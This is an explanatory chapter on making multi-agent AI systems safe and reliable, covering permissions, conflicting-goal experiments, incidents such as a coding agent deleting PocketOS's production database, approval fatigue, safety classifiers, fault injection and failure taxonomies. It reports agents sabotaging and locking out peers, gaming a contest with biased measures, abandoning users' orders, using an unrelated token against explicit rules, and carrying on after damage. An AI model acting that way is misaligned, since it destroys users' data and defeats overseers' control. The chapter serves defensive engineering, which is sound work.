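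Permissions can combine in ways the designer didn't intend. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, neither can leak the records alone, but they can if they exchange messages. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with such sequences, in which each action is allowed but the result is not. Reid and colleagues describe a related failure, the "confused deputy", in which an agent uses its own permissions to carry out another agent's request because it assumes somebody has authorised the request.

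Finally, agents can exhaust a shared resource. In one run of the job-queue experiment described earlier, they sent so many requests that the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic had given these agents no other way to coordinate. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but whether agents would follow those rules depends on the model and its instructions. A designer who controls the queue can limit the number of requests directly.

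### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have conflicting goals. It instructed three copies of a model, each on its own machine, to migrate the same Python program on a fourth machine, each to a different language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce among all three agents. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents recognised that they had conflicting orders, repaired the damage and asked a human to step in.

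Agents can do harm before they reach a truce. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. A truce also doesn't give the users what they asked for. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a speed contest between programming languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers abandoned their users' orders.

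Better judgment clearly helped, but the designer could have prevented the conflict by letting only one agent replace the program on the shared machine. The other two agents' attempts would then have been blocked, giving them a reason to ask somebody. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents may also treat their peers' misconduct as a justification for their own, as happened in 2026 when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

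### From first error to lost data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and looked for an access token that would let it do so.

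The agent found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The volume held live customer data, and Railway's programming interface deleted it in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest restorable copy was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

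Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site. Its web dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway has since added the same delay to its programming interface. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

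The agent's wrong guess was only the first step. A narrower token would have blocked the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse, whichever model the agent ran on. The agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, and they didn't stop it. (Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action.)

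The second case is smaller and more disputed. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a system, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service for customers was disrupted for 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and denies a report of a second outage. The agent's choice and the misconfigured role may both have contributed, since a badly configured role can permit an agent's drastic action. Amazon now requires a second person's review for production access.

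A third case is less well documented. Landymore reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (October 2026) that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had access to the production server.

These cases seem to have involved single agents, but in a team, each additional agent with access to the same files is another that might find a forgotten token. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a loss that nobody could fully reverse. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. People are more likely to report dramatic losses, so these figures don't show how often agents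 cause damage. But weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 reports, compared with 168 for the model's mistakes, so the harness may be a good place to look for remedies.

### Permissions and owners

Under the principle of least permission, each agent gets only the access its role requires. In the chemical pipeline, the research agent needs to fetch web pages but doesn't need to write to the label database. Reid and colleagues advise that an agent that starts other agents should generally pass on only a subset of its own permissions. These limits apply to each agent separately, but agents that exchange messages can combine their permissions. The designer should therefore also list what any group of such agents could do together, and remove a permission or a channel if the list includes something forbidden.

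Delegation can also hide where an instruction came from. A worker receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's would normally appear, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses a classifier to decide whether to allow an agent's actions, therefore checks the task when one agent hands it to another and checks the worker's actions again when the results come back.

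Written instructions can't replace permissions. In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28, the instructions had dropped out of its context when the harness shortened a long session. Restricting a file itself also works better than blocking particular commands, because an agent that can't use the usual delete command can delete the file with a short script, and a restriction on the file applies to both methods.

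Tight permissions take work to set up and block some legitimate actions, which tempts people to switch them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so an agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Temporarily allowing deletion only in the folder that needs cleaning would be safer.

Letting only one agent change each resource prevents conflicting edits. *CoAgent* (2026) lists three methods that current systems use: running one agent at a time, assigning each agent its own part to change, or giving each agent a separate copy and merging the copies at the end. The first method loses the speed of parallel work. The second requires the designer to know in advance what each agent will need to change, and the third reveals conflicts only after the agents have finished.

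Another option is to check each edit as it arrives. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) accepts an edit only if the file being edited, and everything the agent read to write the edit, is unchanged since the agent last read it. In the earlier example, this would reject agent B's new file because the file with the renamed function had changed, which a check of only the new file would miss.

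An agent whose change is rejected has to read the files again and redo its work. If each attempt takes two minutes and the files change every ten minutes, the agent needs about 1.2 attempts on average. If they change every minute, it needs about seven, so it is better to give a busy file a single owner. The check also doesn't test whether the combined result makes sense, which *S-Bus* (2026) treats as a separate question. The paper notes that three common frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent may write to shared text.

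### Actions that agents can repeat or undo

Some actions have the same result however often an agent performs them. Setting the stock level to 40 twice still leaves it at 40, whereas subtracting 10 twice removes 20. For a payment, the orchestrator can attach a unique number to the order, and the payment system can ignore any further request with that number. The number has to belong to the order, because two workers that each generated their own would still pay twice. The payment system has to support such numbers and keep a record of them.

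Other actions are safe because somebody can undo them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can return to an earlier state. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS, and users had to step in less often.

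An agent can't undo reading a password or sending an email, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files. Undoing a change also requires somebody to notice it in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon can end before anyone returns to work on Monday, so backups need to last longer than the delay. They also need to be stored where no agent can delete them.

### Smaller steps, limits and stops

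In a staged release, a change reaches a small part of the system first. Suppose agents have to rewrite the labels of 5,000 products, and a program lets them change 50 and then pauses them for a check. A fault that would have ruined every label ruins only 50. But a fault that affects one label in a hundred has only about a 40% chance of appearing in that batch, so passing the first stage is weak evidence that rare faults are absent. A trial with a few agents can also miss problems that depend on their number, such as the flooded job queue. Each stage also takes time.

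Rate limits restrict how much damage agents can do before somebody notices. If an agent wrongly deletes 100 records a minute and nobody notices for half an hour, 3,000 records are gone. With a limit of one deletion a minute, about 30 are lost. The limit has to cover the whole group, because 80 agents that each keep to one deletion a minute can still delete 80 records a minute between them. Rate limits also slow down legitimate bursts of work, and they don't help when a single action does all the damage, as at PocketOS.

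An automatic stop halts an agent when something looks wrong. In auto mode, Claude Code stops and turns to the user after a classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If false alarms are spread evenly, an agent could take about 5,000 harmless actions before reaching the limit of 20. Stopping an agent may leave its background programs running, so they need separate time limits. It can also leave a job half done, for example when the agent has reduced the stock but not sent the order. Where possible, the system should stop agents between jobs.

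### Human approval

People who are asked to approve every action soon stop reading the requests. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

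The testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. Still, Claude Code users approve 97% of such requests in normal use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust. It recommends that each request show whether the action can be undone.

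Asking users for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of these 7. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18 but let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system asked, they usually said yes.

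*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a different way to reduce the number of requests. The system always blocks certain dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Approving every action or only irreversible ones

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If a company's agents took 100,000 actions, 800 of them irreversible, and got 1% of each kind wrong, they would make 8 irreversible mistakes and 992 reversible ones.

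If a reviewer has to approve everything, assume that they catch 5% of mistakes, the rate that Anthropic's testers had reached after 50 requests. If they approve only the irreversible actions, assume 17%, the rate early in a session. With so few requests, the reviewer could also spend five minutes on each instead of ten seconds. Suppose that this raises the catch rate to 80%, a figure the company would have to test:

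| | Every action, 10 seconds each | Irreversible actions, 10 seconds each | Irreversible actions, 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Reviewer's time | 278 hours | 2.2 hours | 67 hours |
| Irreversible mistakes that get through | 7.6 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Reversible mistakes that get through | 942 | 992 | 992 |

Asking less often saves a lot of time but by itself prevents only about one more irreversible mistake. Most of the benefit comes from spending some of the saved time on checking properly.

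The system also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it misses a share m of them and the reviewer catches a share d of the mistakes they see, the number of irreversible mistakes that get through is

8 × (1 − d(1 − m))

With careful review and m = 0.1, this rises from 1.6 to about 2.2. With quick review, requiring approval only for irreversible actions is still better than requiring it for everything if the system recognises at least 30% of the irreversible ones.

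An automated classifier could do some of the reviewing. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its orders, the auto mode classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At 17%, about 1.4 of the 8 irreversible mistakes would get through without any human review, and roughly 400 harmless actions would be blocked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. The person who gave the order is well placed to catch that kind of mistake, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

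The 992 reversible mistakes also need attention, because they can be reversed only for a while. If the company notices 1% of them too late, about ten more mistakes become permanent, which is more than all the irreversible mistakes in the example.

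## Testing a multi-agent system and tracing its failures

Permissions and backups limit the damage a mistake can do, but developers also need to find out which mistakes their system makes, preferably before users encounter them. A sensible order is to list the ways the system could fail, test each agent alone, test the handoffs, inject faults, run the whole system, and read the traces of the runs that failed. The early tests take less work and make it easier to identify the faulty part, but only the later ones can reveal failures in which every agent did its part correctly.

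### Listing the ways to fail

Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in reliability engineering, starts from the parts of a system. For each part, engineers ask how it could fail, how that would affect the whole, and what would reveal it. For the chemical pipeline, with its research agent, capture agent and three voting safety agents, the analysis might begin like this:

| Part | Way to fail | Effect on the list of H-codes | What would reveal it |
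|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Opens the page for a salt of the substance | Codes for the wrong substance | Comparing the page's identifier with the user's |
| Capture agent | Cuts off the end of a long page | Missing codes | Checking that the page's last heading is in the images |
| One safety agent | Misreads a code | Usually none, because the other two outvote it | A split vote |
| All safety agents | Overlook the same footnote | Missing codes | Nothing in the present design |
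| Voting program | Counts "H225" and "h225" as different codes | A correct code may lose the vote | A test with handwritten inputs |

The fourth row shows where the design needs another check. To decide what to fix first, engineers often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. The product can be misleading because a rare but lethal failure (10 × 2 × 5) ranks the same as a common but trivial one (2 × 10 × 5).

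A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as "the user receives a wrong list". Engineers write the possible causes below it and join them with OR if any one is enough, or with AND if several must coincide. Here the list is wrong if

- the research agent opens the wrong page AND the identifier check misses it, OR
- the capture agent cuts off part of the page, OR
- at least two safety agents make the same mistake.

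If the events are independent, probabilities joined by AND multiply, and small probabilities joined by OR roughly add up. Suppose the research agent opens the wrong page for 5% of substances and the check misses a tenth of those, which leaves an error in 0.5% of cases. If the capture agent also fails 5% of the time and the vote fails 2.8% of the time, the total failure rate is about 8%. Improving the identifier check could lower that total by at most half a percentage point, so it makes sense to start with the capture agent, the largest source of failure.

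Multiplying the probabilities is wrong if the two events can have the same cause, as when the check gets its identifier from the research agent. The probability of that branch then goes back to 5%.

Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the failure in advance. An analysis that examines one part at a time would probably not have predicted the flooded job queue.

### Testing agents and handoffs

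A test of a single agent needs inputs with known answers, such as 100 saved page images for the safety agents. Some should be inputs the agent ought to reject, such as an image of an error page. The tester should run each input several times, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Agents that pass these tests can still fail when they work together. Suppose a safety agent reads 95% of clean page images correctly, but only 88% of the images that the capture agent actually produces. The 7-point drop comes from the handoff, and neither agent's own test would show it. A handoff test therefore gives the receiving agent real output from the sending agent.

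A test should also compare the task as the user wrote it with the task as the worker received it. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the manager of a team had passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question. A program can do the simplest version of this comparison on every run by checking that each field the receiver needs has arrived unchanged.

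### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and observing what the system does. *When Messages Go Wrong* points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. In the chemical pipeline, a tester could replace nicotine's page with the page for one of its salts and see whether any agent or program flags the swap. The share of such faults that the system corrects is an estimate, for that kind of fault only, of c in the formula for sequences, where c is the share of errors repaired.

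The tester also needs a normal run for comparison. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and records matching traces of the normal and faulty runs. Users still have to compare the traces themselves.

The broadest test of this kind is by Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, which covers 15 types of fault:

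| Where the fault lies | Fault types | How the researchers inject them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A plan nobody can carry out; missing critical information | Rewrite an agent's output |
| Memory | Lost history; a context too long for the agent to process | Cut or compress the stored messages |
| Reasoning | Invented facts | Rewrite an agent's output |
| Tool use | Wrong tool; wrong values; wrong format | Rewrite the tool request |
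| Configuration | Conflicting roles; blind trust in another agent | Change an agent's standing instructions |
| User's instructions | Contradictions; vagueness | Change the user's request |
| Communication | Messages sent back to the sender; repeated messages; messages sent to the wrong agents | Change the routing |

Another model, GPT-5-mini, writes the faults that have to sound plausible, such as an invented fact. The researchers then take the tasks the system completed without the fault and calculate the share it still completes with the fault. This share is the robustness score.

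They tested three systems, each on GPT-5 and on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of stages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents shop on a simulated website by talking to each other. The ranges below cover both models:

| Fault | MetaGPT (sequence) | Table-Critic (correction loop) |
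|---|---|---|
| A plan nobody can carry out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |
| Faulty user instructions | at most 14% | 17–41% |

The correction loop helped with every fault in the table, but least with faulty instructions from the user, probably because a judge given the same wrong instructions has nothing better to compare the answer with. When planning output lost critical information, MetaGPT still completed over 90% of its tasks, compared with about 67% for Camel, because its agents could find the missing information in a shared pool of messages.

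The comparison between structures is rough, since each system had its own tasks and prompts. Each test was also run only once. Agents don't always succeed twice on the same task, so part of the loss would probably occur without any fault. This is especially likely in Camel, which completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks to begin with. Anyone repeating the experiment could measure this part of the loss with a second fault-free run and subtract it.

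Communication faults did little harm, with scores above 93%, but the researchers could test them only in MetaGPT. These faults repeat or misdirect messages without changing their content, and MetaGPT's ordinary code filters out duplicates and messages meant for other roles. This may be why the result differs so much from that of *When Messages Go Wrong*, where most injected faults ended in task failure.

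Correcting a fault doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds. The systems corrected every faulty tool request they noticed, but in the worst case only about 61% of the runs with these corrections reached their goal.

### When the stronger model does worse

In the most surprising experiment in *MAS-FIRE*, researchers told Table-Critic's judge agent to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then put errors into the answering agent's reasoning. Of the tasks each model had solved without these faults, the system still solved 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction and approved the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and checked anyway.

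A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one fault in one system. GPT-5 was the more robust model when MetaGPT received invented facts (45% against 23%) or an impossible plan (56% against 44%). GPT-5 also arguably did what a developer would normally want, since a judge that ignores its instructions is a liability when they are right. Jia and colleagues suggest that agents should stop or raise a flag when an instruction conflicts with other evidence. Keeping a judge's instructions where no other agent can edit them would also help. A developer who switches to a stronger model should repeat the fault tests rather than assume the new model will pass them.

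### Running the whole system in stages

Developers can start testing a whole system with generated inputs. *FLARE* (2026) uses fuzzing, in which a program tries many varied inputs and builds further ones from those that trigger new behaviour. It found 56 previously unknown failures in 16 open-source multi-agent applications. Deciding what counts as a failure is the hard part, because descriptions of what each agent should do are usually scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files.

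Real inputs expose people and data to the system's mistakes, so that exposure should grow gradually. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a method for this on behalf of Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It starts from the observation that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and asks an organisation to look for six kinds of group failure:

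- one agent's unreliability cascades through the others;
- agents misunderstand or lose what others tell them;
- agents built on similar models all fail in the same way;
- agents conform to one another's mistaken views;
- agents misjudge what others know or intend;
- agents with different goals produce a result that nobody wanted.

The organisation then tests the system in stages, starting with simplified simulations and moving towards real use only as the evidence improves. It combines simulation, benchmarks, observation of the running system and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), because each method can mislead in different ways. The main concern is validity, which is whether a test result is evidence of how the agents will behave in use.

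The developer could test the hazard-label system in stages, first running the agents on saved web pages. The agents could then use the live website while employees continue to make the real labels and a program compares the two sets. After that, the system could label one low-risk product line with human approval. The developer can't learn from saved pages how the agents handle changes to the website, or from the comparison whether employees will stop checking labels once they rely on the system. The developer should set the condition for moving to the next stage before seeing the results, because otherwise a disappointing result will be easy to excuse.

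The method depends on one organisation being able to inspect, change and stop every agent. Reid and colleagues call this "singular governance" in their 2026 report. When some agents belong to a supplier or customer, no single organisation can carry out all of these tests.

### Choosing which traces to read

Some agents fail silently: they stop early, no tool reports an error, and the final message sounds fine. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested ways of finding such runs among 660 customer-service conversations, of which only 64 had succeeded. Counting steps alone ranked a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time. A language model asked to judge the runs did so 43% of the time, no better than chance, and labeled 99% of the runs failures. The best method, which measured how far the agent's internal activity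 was from its activity in successful runs, was right 79% of the time.

The judge was a fairly small open model with a single prompt, so a current model might do much better. But success on these tasks depended on the final state of a database, and a polite closing message looks much the same whether the task succeeded or failed. If there is an expected result, comparing the database with it is a better test.

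### The MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the standard list of what goes wrong in multi-agent runs. Six experts first read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and developed the categories from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled small sets of traces separately and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. Their final agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

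OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a check against the experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its own labels were correct. The latest version of the study gives these shares of all observed failures:

| Group | Failure type | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeats a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
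| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
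| Verification (24%) | Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

ChatDev, a simulated software company, failed in typical ways. When asked for a word game without a fixed list of words, it wrote one with a fixed list. It also wrote a chess program that compiled but didn't work properly, and its reviewer agents approved the program because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

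Cemri and colleagues then tried two repairs on ChatDev. New prompts let only senior agents end a discussion and told reviewers to look for unusual cases. This raised success on 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new structure, in which work continued until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied with every review, raised it to 40.6%. These gains are three and five more working programs, which could easily be luck. On a larger and easier set of tasks, success rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the new structure.

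In a second system, which solved mathematics problems, better prompts raised accuracy by about 5 points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped about as much with GPT-4o, but made no significant difference with GPT-4. A fix that works with one model therefore needs retesting when the model changes.

### What the shares can't show

A MAST label describes a symptom, and one symptom can have several causes. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 failed runs. The error had started as a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a faulty task description in 2. A stricter verifier might catch some invented facts, but it wouldn't help if it was checking the answer to the wrong question. (No human checked how reliably the language model had assigned these causes.)

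Some of the failures in the table also do little harm. In a small comparison, MetaGPT disobeyed the task specification in 33% of its successful runs and 17% of its failed ones, but failure to recognise when to stop appeared only in failed runs.

The shares depend heavily on which systems the researchers included. With Qwen2.5 as the model for both systems, failure to recognise when to stop appeared in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs and 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. Weaker models also affect the shares more, because they produce more failures per run. The 200 runs on CodeLlama-7B had 1,381 failure labels, compared with 506 for the 200 runs on Qwen2.5.

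The choice of tasks also affects which failures show up. Withheld information makes up less than 1% of the failures in the table, yet it ruined most group decisions in the hidden-profile experiments. Agents with a shared workspace have less to withhold, and an annotator may not notice a fact that no agent mentions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three MAST types (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context. Those three types account for almost 21% of the failures in the table.

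The shares are a poor forecast for newer models because the main models in the collection, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. The shares also add up to 100%, so they don't measure how often a system fails. If a new model never repeated a step and was otherwise unchanged, incorrect verification would rise from 9.1% to 10.8% of failures even though it happened no more often. The list of 14 types is still a useful starting point for a failure mode analysis, but developers need to count failures in their own traces.

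### Finding the agent and the step

In one of the MAST traces, a supervisor agent repeatedly tried to log in to a phone service with a username in the wrong format. The phone agent had the correct format but didn't send it to the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't request it. Either agent could have prevented the failure, so it isn't obvious which one a developer should fix.

Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and usually divide it into naming the responsible agent and naming the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, with failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Its traces record what the agents wrote but leave out much of what they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 new failures with complete inputs and software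 that can rerun them:

| Benchmark and evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Recording the inputs helped far more than rerunning the system, and it takes little effort. But even with everything available, the methods identified the wrong step two times out of three. These figures are for methods that were given the right answer to the task. Without it, accuracy on full traces fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

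Tracing a failure is difficult partly because people also disagree about which agent and step caused it. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The answer also depends on how the cause is defined. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure becomes inevitable, so if one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, they blame the verifier. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault that led to the failure, so they would blame the agent that invented the fact. In 88 runs from Who&When, the step Wang and colleagues identified matched the benchmark's in 40, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11.

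Some benchmark labels are also doubtful. Who&When includes the 25 Magentic-One runs in which a script printed the final answer after the orchestrator crashed. In 21 of them, the failure is attributed to an agent other than the orchestrator, so a method that correctly identified the crash would score lower.

High scores can be misleading as well. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif used, a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one is right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and the labels put the decisive step at that point. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. The data came mostly from single agents, but the comparison with a simple rule is worth making for teams too.

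Newer benchmarks avoid disputes over labels by creating the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run, injecting an error and recording what follows. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps an error only if it turns success into failure, so the cause is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is already "nearly saturated" on the single-agent runs, so it tests only on multi-agent ones. Injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which often begin as a reasonable assumption in a plan.

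Training a model to trace failures also helps. *AgenTracer*, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Its feedback improved the results of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%, so a tracer can be useful even if it often names the wrong step.

### From a trace to a repair

Since automatic attribution is so often wrong, developers should treat its answer as a suggestion and test it. They can restart the run just before the suspected step, correct that step and see whether the task succeeds. They also need to restart it without the correction, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. If 16 of 20 corrected runs succeed and 6 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the step very probably mattered. The reruns need to use copies of any outside systems, or they will send emails and payments again.

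Searching well before the failure becomes visible can help locate its cause. Wang and colleagues found that in the Who&When runs, the first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of about two thirds of the run later. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) similarly separates the origin of a fault from the moment it takes effect, the first visible deviation and the later symptoms.

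Going back to an earlier state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. Agents that noticed they were stuck often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, and soon got stuck again.

Once a repair works, the developer should keep the original input as a permanent test and rerun it after every change to a prompt, tool or model. The developer should also add the failure to the failure mode table, along with whatever would have revealed it earlier.

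## Estimating the reliability of the whole system

After developers fix the failures they found, they still need to estimate how often the system will fail in use. Average accuracy on a benchmark, usually the most readily available figure, is a poor estimate because the benchmark's mix of inputs differs from real use, an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next run, and most benchmarks are too small to reveal rare failures.

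NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice about statistics for AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A single accuracy score can hide the difference. A reliability estimate needs a third quantity, performance on the requests that users send.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

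Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, a total of 16 correct answers. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

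If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it got wrong in only some runs.

A designer needs to know whether an agent fails consistently on particular inputs or at random. Suppose agent A always fails on the same 10% of inputs, while agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any input. Both have a 10% probability of failure on demand, but a vote among three copies of the same agent can correct most of B's errors and none of A's.

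Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and the models worked without tools, so the 86% is not an estimate for any real use. The result still shows how far accuracy on a single try can overstate consistency.

### Measuring more than the success rate

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics that separate reliability from accuracy. They cover whether an agent behaves the same way across runs, whether it copes with faults and reworded requests, whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its failures do. The metric for consistency of outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task, estimated from several runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that gets the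 same outcome every time it repeats a task scores 1, even if it always fails, so the metric is only useful alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service and general research tasks. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, although accuracy rose considerably. Most models coped well with artificial tool faults, but many were sensitive to the wording of a request.

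Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched their average success rate. That alone doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. On the research tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

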